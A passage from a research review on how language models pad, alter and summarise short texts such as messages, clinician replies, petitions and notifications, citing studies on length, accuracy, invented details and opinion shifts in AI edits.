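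Experiments with text alone support the same conclusion. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% to about 90.5% as the biographies got longer. For 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

To test whether early errors cause later ones, Zhao and colleagues put a mistake in the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue. The second sentence was only half a percentage point less accurate than usual, and the rest was slightly more accurate. A long preceding text didn't reduce accuracy either. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it covered several, so they concluded that the model was running out of facts it had learned well.

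GPT-4o's facts were still mostly right at 500 words because it knew a good deal about its subjects. With a private message, it would run out of facts it knew after a sentence or two.

Uncertainty may also make answers longer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were no more than three words long and told them to be as concise as possible. GPT-4o still exceeded three tokens in 29% of its answers on average. Across the models, these longer answers contained less of the correct answer than the short ones, by about 12 percentage points. In the four models they examined for uncertainty, longer answers were also associated with greater uncertainty.

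One suggested explanation is that when no answer stands out, the model starts with a safe word, perhaps repeating part of the question, and then needs more words to finish the sentence. But hard questions could produce both longer answers and more mistakes without either causing the other. The three-token limit is also so strict that a correct name with one extra detail counts as verbose.

Rewriting a short message may not involve this kind of uncertainty. The model can make the request polite without knowing why the dentist appointment moved. Missing facts become a problem only when something else calls for a longer text, such as a learned length, a reward, the wording of the request or a form with required fields. Vohra's results with missing medical images also suggest that a lack of material is not enough by itself to make a model invent context, because two of the three models invented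 fewer diagnoses when the prompt gave no details about the patient.

### Comparing the predictions

The explanations lead to different expectations about three comparisons.

| Explanation | Do base models expand short texts? | Does preference training increase expansion? | Does expansion stop when only spelling needs correcting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned lengths | Yes | Not necessarily | Mostly, because corrected texts are usually as long as their originals |
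| Rewards for longer answers | No more than their training texts would suggest | Yes, if the reward favours length or added points | Not necessarily, because the habit may carry over between tasks |
| An implied gap | Less, because they may not treat the text as a request | Only if it makes models more responsive to what requests imply | Yes |
| Too few facts | Yes, if something makes them write at length | Only if it creates pressure for fuller answers | Yes, because there is no space to fill |

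Researchers have only partly made each comparison. Perez and colleagues found that texts settled at shorter lengths with two instruction-tuned models than with their base versions. But the tuned models may also have had preference training, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of instruction tuning.

There is much more evidence on preference training itself, including the doubling of Qwen3-8B's answers, but it comes from chat and question-answering tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues' evidence on grammar-only edits comes from essays, which are much longer than messages.

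A better test would give one model the same short, complete messages at its base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained stages, with instructions to correct the spelling, improve the text or elaborate on it. Researchers would need to count added claims as well as words.

These explanations can all be true at once. In the formula for preference training, π<sub>ref</sub> reflects the lengths the model has already learned, and the reward r can favour longer answers on top of them. Both depend on the prompt x, which includes the word "improve" or "elaborate" along with the source text. A slight tendency to write a full-length email, a reward for thoroughness and a request that implies something is missing can therefore reinforce one another. None of them supplies the missing facts, such as why the dentist appointment was moved or who moved it.

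## What happens to short texts when models edit or draft for people?

When a model drafts a message for someone, the message is usually longer than what that person would have written. Model edits can also change a text's meaning, even if its length stays the same. Most studies behind these findings didn't vary the length of the text people supplied, so they can't show whether short texts fare worse than long ones.

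### Replies to patients

Clinicians' replies to patients are a useful test of drafting because they are short and hospitals keep the real ones, which can be compared with a model's drafts. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, gave language models a patient's message and a summary of the patient's medical record, then compared each draft with a clinician's reply. Across three sets of messages, the clinicians' replies averaged 53, 70 and 55 words. The models received no notes from the clinician, so they had little information about what the clinician wanted to say.

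To score a draft, a separate model took each sentence of the clinician's reply and looked for matching content in the draft. It agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time. The matches give two scores:

precision = matching content ÷ all content in the draft

recall = matching content ÷ all content in the clinician's reply

Suppose a clinician's reply makes 5 points, a model's draft makes 15, and 2 points appear in both. The draft's precision is 2 ÷ 15, or 13%, and its recall is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The clinician would have to delete 13 points and add 3.

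Three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers did worse than this. Their drafts averaged 7% precision and 26% recall on the set with 53-word replies, and 12% and 31% on the set with 70-word replies. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of how long the drafts were, because the matching content cancels out:

recall ÷ precision = content in the draft ÷ content in the clinician's reply

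By this estimate, the drafts contained about 3.7 times as much as the clinicians' replies in one set and 2.6 times as much in the other.

Seegmiller and colleagues then trained the same models on about 144,000 real exchanges. Precision rose to 15% and 22%, but recall fell to 16% and 17%. The drafts' estimated length also fell, to roughly that of the clinicians' own replies. Clinicians would have less to delete from these drafts, but they would also find less of what they wanted. Training on short replies seems to have been enough to make the drafts short, which fits the idea that models write to a length they learned in training. It did much less to make the drafts match what a particular clinician would say.

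Low precision doesn't mean the rest of a draft was invented. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, precision was only 26% and recall was 25%. On the same messages, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 20% precision and 38% recall. Its drafts covered more of the clinician's reply than a colleague's did, but they were about twice as long.

The small models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, while clinicians did so in 34% and 19% of replies. But the models asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, compared with 36% for clinicians. The 36% may be higher than in ordinary practice, because many clinicians wrote with a list of suggested themes that included such questions. Even so, the models mostly offered answers where a clinician might have asked for more information. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*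 describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require a change of diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

Whether such drafts save work depends on how we count. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two scores into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

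They interpret F1 as the share of editing that a draft saves, which would be about a quarter for their best models. But the algebra gives that saving only in comparison with deleting the whole draft and then writing a reply, whereas a clinician without a draft would only have to write the reply.

Among the commercial models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, with 20% precision and 43% recall. For a 100-word reply, that means a draft of about 215 words, of which 43 match the reply. The clinician would delete 172 words and write 57. Editing the draft is less work than writing all 100 words only if reading and deleting a word takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one.

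Timothy Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, makes a similar point in Dartmouth's account. He says colleagues tell him that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft may be better off starting over. The remark about shorter messages is an impression, since the study didn't vary length.

### Longer than people write for themselves

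The extra length is easiest to see when a person's own answer would be very short. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee et al., 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered common questions about cataract surgery. Answers they wrote from scratch averaged 90 characters, or about 15 words. When they started from GPT-4o drafts, their final answers averaged 335 characters if they edited the drafts directly and 352 if they told the model what to change.

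The doctors complained that the model turned advice that needed one or two sentences into several paragraphs. One doctor would answer "Can I swim after surgery?" with a plain "no", and said that with AI "a short answer becomes a long answer". They may have had the worst cases in mind, because the average draft had only about 60 words. The doctors' most common edits were deletions, and they almost always removed closing advice to consult a doctor.

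But other doctors, who didn't know which answers had started as drafts, rated the longer, draft-based answers as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. Some of the doctors' short answers probably left out things patients needed. No patients rated the answers, so we don't know which they would have preferred. The drafts also answered patients' questions rather than expanding the doctors' own words, and the researchers didn't vary the length of the questions.

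Emails also grew longer. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered emails on their phones in three ways: without AI, with a tool that wrote the whole reply, and with a tool that suggested single sentences and offered to improve the result. Each person had a briefing with the facts to convey in the reply, but the model, Llama 3 8B, did not receive it.

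Replies averaged 302 characters without AI, 536 with the whole-reply tool and 483 with the sentence tool. Among replies written with the sentence tool, those that went through the "improve" step averaged 524 characters and the rest averaged 391. People chose when to use "improve", so the step may not explain the whole difference. Some also pressed the "improve" button before writing anything, which made the model write the entire reply.

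Added greetings and closings explain little of this growth, because more than 90% of the replies people typed themselves already had a greeting and about 86% had a closing. The model supplied most of the extra text, since people averaged 322 keystrokes per reply without AI and 147 with the whole-reply tool.

The clearest problem appeared when people gave the model no input. Of these 83 replies, 49% missed a key point in the briefing, compared with 13% of those typed by hand. For example, the briefing for a school reunion said the person was unavailable on a certain date, which the model had no way of knowing. The researchers thought most of the replies that departed from the briefing would still have been believable. The incoming emails varied in length, but the researchers didn't test how this affected the length of the replies.

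Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied a tool on the website Change.org that writes a petition from a short description of a cause. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before people in Australia. The researchers could therefore estimate the tool's effect by subtracting one change from another:

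effect = change in the three countries − change in Australia

Access to the tool increased the median petition from 110 to about 165 words. That figure covers everyone who had access, but the researchers estimate that just over half of the petitions used the tool, so its effect on those was probably larger. They had no data on the length of the descriptions, so they couldn't compare short ones with long ones.

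The longer petitions did no better. The share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.7 percentage points, and the share that received a comment within a month didn't clearly change. Before the tool arrived, longer petitions with more complex wording tended to be more successful, but this link weakened afterwards. Perhaps length stopped being a sign that the writer cared once the tool could turn a short description into a long petition.

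Petitions also became more alike, with average embedding similarity rising by about 9%. Some of that increase may come from length alone, since Liu and Shu found that longer texts get higher similarity scores under some embedding models.

The table compares the three studies.

| Type of text | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers (drafts edited directly) | 90 characters | 335 characters | 245 characters | 3.7 |
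| Email replies (whole-reply tool) | 302 characters | 536 characters | 234 characters | 1.8 |
| Petitions (median) | 110 words | 165 words | 55 words | 1.5 |

The shortest texts grew most in proportion, but the amount added was fairly similar in all three cases (55 words is about 330 characters). A model that adds a fixed amount to every text would produce this pattern, but the evidence for that explanation is weak because the tasks, models and writers all differed. The Dartmouth results also don't fit it. The clinicians' 53-word replies were about as long as the emails, yet the drafts seem to have been 3.7 times as long as those replies.

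### LLM inflation

Sometimes a sender needs to write a long text for a recipient who wants a short one. The computer scientist Laurence Tratt calls this "LLM inflation" in a 2025 blog post of the same name. In Tratt's example, Bob's employer requires a four-paragraph business case for a new computer, so Bob asks a model to write one explaining why he needs to replace his "old, slow computer". His manager doesn't want to read four paragraphs, asks a model for a one-sentence summary, and approves the request.

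Tratt contrasts this with data compression, which shrinks a file before it is sent and restores it on arrival. Here the text grows before it is sent and shrinks when it arrives.

The kind of compression Tratt describes returns exactly what went in, but Bob's message comes back slightly changed. The manager's summary includes a claim that Bob didn't put in his prompt, that the old computer makes him unproductive. That is an easy inference and probably what the employer wanted to hear. But if the model had filled out the business case by inventing weekly crashes, the summary might well have included them, and the manager would have assumed that Bob had reported them.

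Tratt blames the demand for length more than the tools, and suggests that organisations may be rewarding wasted time or hiding unclear thinking. In Bob's case, therefore, the expansion was requested, whereas someone who asks only for a more polite message has not asked for a longer one. Tratt reports having seen the pattern several times but does not measure how common it is.

### A number, some notes or a full paragraph

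One study did vary how much the writer supplied while keeping the length of the output roughly constant. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in Britain each rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words about their views. A model then received just one of these. If it got the rating or the bullet points, it had to write a paragraph of 100 to 150 words. If it got the paragraph, it had to "improve" or "rewrite" it without changing the length.

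About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved and rated the writers and their texts. The researchers measured distortion as the difference between ratings of a person's own paragraph and ratings of the AI-assisted version, including any edits by the writer.

| What the model received | Average distortion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A rating only | 10.5 |
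| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

Distortion was greater when the writer supplied less, but supplying bullet points hardly reduced it compared with supplying only a rating. If missing information were the main cause, the bullet points would probably have helped more, because they contained the writer's reasons and the rating didn't. A likelier explanation is that readers respond largely to wording. The model chooses nearly all of the wording when it is given a rating or bullet points, but it can work from the writer's own sentences when it is given a full paragraph.

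The results don't show how many claims the models invented, so bullet points might have prevented many of them without much effect on how readers saw the writer. The tasks also differed, since a model has more freedom when writing a new paragraph than when revising an old one. Still, the comparison suggests that people who want to sound like themselves should write the sentences, even rough ones, instead of only listing their points.

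### Edits that change the meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues found that models made large changes to existing text even when asked for small ones, although a model has less need to add anything when the text already exists. The researchers used 86 student essays that the students had revised after reading an expert's comments. They gave the models the same first drafts and comments so they could compare the models' edits with the students' own.

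The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in embedding space, in many directions. The models' edits moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked to correct grammar or make minimal edits. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so these shifts alone don't show that the models changed the essays' arguments.

Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Losing that many pronouns makes an essay less personal, though it needn't change any claim.

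Length can reveal little about what a model changed in a text. In one printed example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to expand an essay but cut one passage from 70 words to 56, though the essay as a whole may still have grown. The model removed a reference to *Back to the Future* and added that the spread of self-driving cars "presents a complex dual potential". The researchers didn't vary the length of the essays, which seem to be the same ones that Llama 3.1 shortened in *CLEAR*.

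Changing one word can matter more than adding a sentence. In Kaliutau's November 2026 audit, "roughly 1.5 percent" became "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true figure were 1.49%, that change would make a correct statement false.

Kaliutau made these alterations deliberately, so they don't show how often models make them when editing. The possible unplanned changes in 20 of the 24 reviewed rewrites are better evidence, because Gemma 4 31B, which wrote them, was instructed to keep every fact and qualification and to stay within 15% of the original length. In one passage, the writer said that "much of" what we know rests on other people's knowledge. In the rewrite, our expertise is "merely a byproduct" of other people's hidden labour, which is a stronger claim. Only one reviewer checked these rewrites, and some of the possible changes may be matters of interpretation. The passages had 47 to 262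 words, but Kaliutau doesn't compare the short ones with the long ones.

Social media posts are closer in length to private messages. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had models improve short posts on contested subjects such as abortion and climate change. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning and to keep each post to two or three sentences.

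The researchers used a set of classifiers to score the opinion in each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They then calculated how far the model had moved it:

shift = score of the new post − score of the original

Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards approval on five of the six subjects and away from it on atheism. Random changes would have produced shifts that averaged about zero, but the model's shifts didn't on any subject. Other models mostly showed similar patterns.

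*AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, states that the models changed the direction of posts. This is too strong, because the main analysis excluded posts that switched sides. The remaining posts became somewhat more or less favourable. The scores also come from embeddings, so a more polished style could account for part of the shift.

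In the paper's opening example, someone writes that "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students", and the improved version calls for embracing AI's potential to "revolutionize education for every student". The text grows only from 12 words to 15, but it loses the writer's "might".

Tsirtsis and colleagues limited length but didn't vary it, so their study shows that meaning can shift in very short texts, but not that it shifts more in them than in long ones. Some of the original posts may also have been shorter than two or three sentences, in which case the instruction would have encouraged the model to lengthen them.

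### Long documents and repeated edits

Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) did vary the size of the text, but with much longer documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, they tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music and programming. Each test used pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model split a set of accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. Any difference from the original accounts was an error.

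After 20 edits, documents edited by the three best models had lost about 25% of their content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Most of this damage built up gradually. The three best models still scored about 95% after the first two edits, which suggests that a single edit damaged only 2 or 3% of the content.

Larger documents fared worse, but the documents in the main experiment had thousands of tokens, so it may not follow that short messages are safer. The researchers also avoided tasks that only involved adding material, and their scores don't separate what a model added from what it lost. The experiment provides good evidence that errors accumulate over many edits, but almost none about whether a model pads an eight-word message.

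### Why the changes stay in

People usually don't remove unwanted additions before sending a text. The doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study left 76% of drafts unchanged when they could edit them directly. People using the whole-reply email tool sent 78% of generated drafts without editing them, and writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left 77% of the AI paragraphs unchanged. These rates are similar even though the tasks were very different, but participants in a study may take less care than they would with their own correspondence.

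Some of the doctors knowingly left in advice that differed from their own. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". The time saved also came from leaving drafts alone. Answers took an average of 52 seconds to write from scratch and 28 seconds with a draft, but 50 seconds when doctors changed the draft. A doctor who corrected every draft might therefore save almost no time.

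Many people also prefer the model's version. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study chose the AI paragraph over their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so they didn't choose the AI's to avoid work. About half of those who preferred the AI text said it reflected their opinion better. In the email study, only 5 of 126 people preferred to write without AI.

Readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as much more informative (by 23 points out of 100) and somewhat clearer, and thought the writers were more confident, more optimistic and better educated. They also rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme. Writers welcomed the gain in clarity, but most didn't want to seem more extreme.

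Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme made no measurable difference. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, those who saw the warning edited the AI paragraphs about as often as the others and were about as likely to prefer them. They may have thought the better writing was worth the exaggeration, or they may not have noticed the exaggeration in their own paragraph, since a general warning doesn't tell a writer which words to change.

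People can be satisfied with a text even when they notice that it doesn't sound like them. In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a model. Heavy users of the model found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access did, but were about as satisfied. People with access chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with.

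Readers may also reward the distortion. In another of Röttger and colleagues' experiments, each reader had 20 pence and could entrust some of it to the writer of a paragraph, who might return a share of the proceeds. Readers entrusted 2.5 pence more when the AI text had strongly changed how the writer came across, and 0.6 pence more when the change was small.

These preferences make the problem harder for developers to fix. Röttger and colleagues built a version that generated several paragraphs and selected the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's stance. It cut the exaggeration of opinions by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 59% to 49%. Preference training on writers' choices would probably bring some of the exaggeration back.

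## Are summaries of short texts less reliable?

Most of the evidence on source length suggests that models summarize short texts better than long ones, even though short texts give them less to work with. But this evidence comes almost entirely from articles, reports and scientific papers, so it is weak evidence about how models summarize an eight-word message.

### Scientific papers, from shortest to longest

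Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries of 4,188 scientific papers with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries were news articles for general readers. The same five models rated every summary from 1 to 5, but a model's ratings of its own summaries didn't count. The table splits the papers into thirds by length and shows how much higher the human summaries scored on average in each third.

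| Source papers | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | +0.26 | +0.18 | −0.03 |
| Middle third | +0.35 | +0.29 | +0.05 |
| Longest third | +0.57 | +0.54 | +0.13 |

The human advantage in faithfulness roughly doubled, from 6.5% to 14% of the four-point rating range. People who rated summaries of 24 of the papers put the overall advantage at 0.37 points, close to the model judges' average of 0.39. Liu and colleagues don't break down the human ratings by length.

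Even the papers in the shortest third probably run to thousands of words. Liu and colleagues don't report the length cutoff for that third, but the average paper has 7,761 tokens and 291 sentences, according to *SciNews* (2024), which describes the collection.

The figures are also differences between two scores, so they don't show whether the models' summaries of long papers were worse or the journalists' were better. And the judges may not have applied a strict definition of faithfulness. When Liu and colleagues checked individual claims against the papers alone, the human articles scored below the average model. Their scores rose once the checkers could also consult the web. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that human writers tend to add real background, which counts as an error when claims are checked against the source alone.

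### Why long sources can look worse than they are

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting hallucinations, reports a similar trend, with longer articles generally having higher hallucination rates. It had models summarise more than 7,700 articles, used its own detector to class each summary as hallucinated or not, and sorted the articles into ten groups by length.

Part of that rise could be simple arithmetic. Vectara's prompt lets a summary run to 20% of the article's length, so a long article can get a long summary, which has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each claim has the same probability e of being unsupported, whatever the other claims are like. The probability that a summary with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

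1 − (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

If e is 1%, this comes to about 5% for a summary with 5 claims and 18% for one with 20. The longer summary is more likely to contain an error, although each of its claims is just as reliable.

Scoring summaries by their share of faithful sentences avoids this problem, and one such score shows no clear trend with source length. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B summarise Wikipedia text of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in up to 30% of the source's length. The score was 83.3% for the shortest sources and 86.8% for the longest, and it rose and fell in between. The study tested one small model on one kind of text, so it doesn't refute Vectara's result, but it is a reason to check what a hallucination rate counts.

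Vectara also found much higher hallucination rates after it replaced an older set of about 1,000 articles with the current one, which includes longer articles. A copy of the older leaderboard on ecosyste.ms lists the best models at 0.6 to 0.8%, while the best rate on the new leaderboard at launch was 3.3%. The new articles are also more technical, and the prompt and the models changed too, so this comparison doesn't show that length caused the increase.

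Long sources are also harder for people to check. For *UniSumEval*, a benchmark of summaries by nine models, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had three people judge each summary sentence against its source. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.63 to 0.78 for the four kinds of shorter text and 0.42 to 0.65 for the five kinds of longer text, even with software highlighting the relevant passages. Some of the apparent decline with length may therefore come from less consistent checking.

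### Errors near the end

The length of the summary seems to matter more consistently than the length of the source. Yang and colleagues divided each summary into five equal parts and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported the claims in each part. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of 8,000-token sources, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. For 1,000-token sources, it fell from 0.77 to 0.69.

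Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern, but Mistral 7B mostly didn't. Even summaries of 100 to 200 words tended to get worse towards the end, and the decline was about the same for short and long sources.

The scoring method may exaggerate the drop. It compares each claim with one source sentence at a time, so a closing remark that draws on several sentences will score badly even if it is accurate. Human summaries of news stories didn't show the same drop under this method, which suggests the method isn't the whole explanation. However, those summaries may seldom end with a general conclusion.

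Yang and colleagues kept the source at 6,000 tokens and had GPT-4o mini write summaries of about 50, 200 or 800 words. The 800-word summaries were markedly less well supported by the source towards the end. The source was roughly 4,500 words, more than five times as long as those summaries, so the model can't have run out of material. A summary's length can therefore make it less reliable even when the source has plenty to summarize. When the source is very short, the model also has to find something to write.

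### A 30-word notice in 15 words and in 100

This example is constructed, like the dentist message. A leisure centre posts the following notice:

> The pool will close at noon on Friday for heating repairs. Lessons booked for that afternoon will move to the same time on Monday. The gym stays open.

The notice has 30 words. A 15-word summary has a length ratio of 0.5:

> Pool closes at noon on Friday for repairs. Afternoon lessons move to Monday, same time.

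It leaves out the gym and doesn't specify which repairs, but the notice supports every claim in it. Now suppose that a program summarises every notice in about 100 words, whatever its length:

> The pool will close at noon on Friday so that engineers can repair the heating system, which has been unreliable in recent weeks. Swimmers should visit on Friday morning. All lessons booked for Friday afternoon will move to the same time on Monday, and instructors will contact anyone affected. The gym will stay open, although changing rooms may be busier than usual. The pool should reopen on Saturday morning, once the water is back to its normal temperature. Staff apologise for any inconvenience and thank all members for their patience.

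This version has 100 words, a length ratio of 3.3. It keeps everything in the notice, but the recent trouble with the heating, the calls from instructors, the busy changing rooms and the Saturday reopening are invented. The Saturday reopening could do harm, because the notice implies only that the pool will be open by Monday, and a family might turn up on Saturday and find it closed.

We can estimate the pressure to add from the number of words the source's claims need. Let C be the number of claims in the source text, w the number of words it takes to express each one, and R the requested length. The number of words left to fill is

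R − C × w

The notice makes about five claims in 30 words, so w is 6. A 100-word summary leaves 70 extra words, which the model can fill only with padding or with claims from elsewhere. For a 15-word summary, the result is −15, so the model has to leave something out or write more tightly. For a 100-word summary of a 3,000-word report, the result is about −2,900.

A fixed word count can thus push a model to add details that a short source doesn't contain. The notice isn't hard to summarise, and without a required length, a model would have little reason to invent a reopening date. The same request can be harmless for one text in an inbox but impossible to meet for the next without padding or invention.

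### What the extra words are worth

The effect of requested length is easiest to see when there is no source text. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% correct at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. This drop understates the effect, because the longer biographies include the well-known facts that a short one would contain.

At 200 words, the share was 92.2%. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the accuracy of the second hundred words is

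2 × 92.2% − 94.5% = 89.9%

The same calculation gives about 89.5% for words 101 to 500, so roughly one added fact in ten was wrong, compared with about one in eighteen in the first hundred words. The estimate is rough because GPT-4o wrote each biography from scratch rather than extending the shorter one.

For example, the 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dates the start of his term as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh to February 2010. The 200-word version wrongly dates his promotion to 2009.

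Narrowing the subject also lowered accuracy by a few points. With 400 words on either a person's early life or their personal life, 82.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 85.4% with 200 words on each.

Older models lost accuracy much sooner. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, looked for a point in each biography where mostly correct facts gave way to mostly incorrect ones. Their score for a split after k facts is

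score(k) = ½ × (share correct before the split + share incorrect after it)

Each biography's score is the highest over all possible splits, so a biography whose facts are all right up to some point and all wrong after it gets 1. Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78 over 500 biographies. Choosing the best split would usually lift even shuffled facts above 0.5, so that average is less striking than it looks. But a comparison with random orderings found a significant pattern in more than 40% of the biographies.

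Cutting each biography at its best split would have raised the share of correct facts from 45% to 82%, but would have kept only 42% of the correct facts. A model can't do this in practice, because finding the split requires knowing which facts are wrong. Spataru and colleagues also tried stopping whenever the end marker was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. This gave 70% accuracy but left about five facts per biography and kept only 19% of the correct ones.

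These results carry over to summaries only in part, because no training data could tell a model when a local pool will reopen.

### Summarising a topic the source doesn't cover

Users may also ask for a summary of something the source doesn't contain. For example, someone might ask for a summary of the pool's refund policy based on the notice, which doesn't mention refunds.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested this with news articles and conversations of about 750 words each, in sets of two to ten. In 250 cases, they asked for a summary of a topic that fitted the general theme but that none of the documents discussed. They told the models to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant.

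GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but still wrote one in about 29% of cases with news articles. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

These rates count any summary a model produced, so they don't measure how often it invented content. A model could have listed real points from the documents that were unrelated to the topic. Belem and colleagues read more than 700 points from their other summaries and found that this was one of the most common faults. In the news summaries, claims that the documents contradicted or didn't support made up no more than 9% of any model's errors.

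Models became less likely to decline as the number of documents rose, and the drop was steepest for conversations. This again suggests that shorter inputs are safer, perhaps because it is easier to tell that a topic is missing from two documents than from ten. But the smallest sets still held about 1,500 words, and each added document also brought more nearly relevant material, so extending the trend to a 30-word notice would be a guess.

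### Turning much text into little

According to a rule of thumb from the developer Laurie Voss, which Willison (2025) reposted, models are probably great at turning a large amount of text into a smaller amount, "so-so" at producing about as much as they received, and not worth using to produce more. Voss offers this as practical advice and gives no data.

The second half of the rule fits much of the evidence. Models that expanded shortened advertisements recovered almost nothing of the originals, and the pool notice shows why a high length ratio leads to padding or invention. The first half is too optimistic, because several leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's new leaderboard, even though the prompt limited summaries to a fifth of the original length and to information in the passage.

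The rule also depends on word counts, which can be a poor measure of how much information a model has. "Tell me a bio of Harrison Ford" has seven words, so a 500-word answer has a length ratio of about 71. The rule implies that the model should fail at this request, but GPT-4o's 500-word biographies were mostly correct. A better rule would compare the length of the requested text with all the information the model has about the particular case, whether from the source or from training. For a private message, the source is usually the only information available.

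No published study appears to test the rule directly. Researchers could give a model a short text and ask for summaries half as long, equally long and three times as long, then count the unsupported claims in each. Yang and colleagues varied the requested length, but all their summaries were much shorter than the source.

### Notifications and other very short sources

A model can add a false claim while shortening a text that is already brief. MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) describes two examples that Apple's notification summaries produced on the same day. One said that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, though the final had not yet taken place. The other presented a story about a Brazilian tennis player as being about Rafael Nadal. These cases don't show how often such errors happen, because nobody counted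 the summaries that were right.

The nonprofit AI Forensics tested Apple's model more systematically in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026). It used 70,000 constructed scenarios that mention two people with different jobs and then a pronoun that could refer to either. The summary assigned the pronoun to one of them in 77% of cases. About two-thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as taking "she" to mean the nurse rather than the surgeon.

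In another 900 scenarios, the summary included an invented association 15% of the time. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* gives an example in which one of two clients has tested positive. The original text doesn't specify which one, but the summary attributes the result to the client described as gay.

This is the same kind of error as "my dentist appointment". Shortening may make it more likely, since "one of the two clients" takes more words than "the client".

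The test still can't show that brevity causes such errors, because AI Forensics didn't compare the scenarios with longer versions. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, so the rates don't apply to ordinary notifications. The rate also depended on the model. Google's Gemma 3 1B, which is about a third of the size, invented associations in only 6% of the same 900 scenarios, less than half the larger model's rate.

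Existing benchmarks contain some very short texts, but not as a separate group. In Lee and colleagues' survey of eleven benchmarks, two include sources of only 8 words, and one consists of conversations averaging 130 words. They class any type of text averaging under 900 words as short, which would put the dentist message in the same group as a full news story. No published test appears to isolate the effect of length for notifications, brief notes or short transcripts.

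A test of whether summaries of short texts are less reliable would have to separate the number of words from the number of claims, which usually rise together. One set of sources could state the same five facts in 30, 60 and 120 words, and another could fit 5, 10 and 15 facts into the same 120 words. If brevity itself is the problem, summaries of the first set should become less reliable as the sources get shorter.

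When Lee and colleagues removed personal details such as names from the source texts, all nine models hallucinated more in their summaries. This gives more reason to worry about a message that is missing information than about one that is merely short.

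## What keeps a model from adding what the writer did not say?

A word limit is the simplest way to stop a model from turning eight words into forty. Models now keep to short limits fairly well, but a limit controls only length, and the text may still contain invented details. Other remedies restrict how far a model may depart from the source text or leave the checking to the user.

### How well models keep to length limits

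Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, gave 26 models 360 writing tasks at ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. Each length came in three versions: exactly, at most and at least that many words. For exact lengths, the score depends on how far the output misses the target:

deviation = (words written − words requested) ÷ words requested

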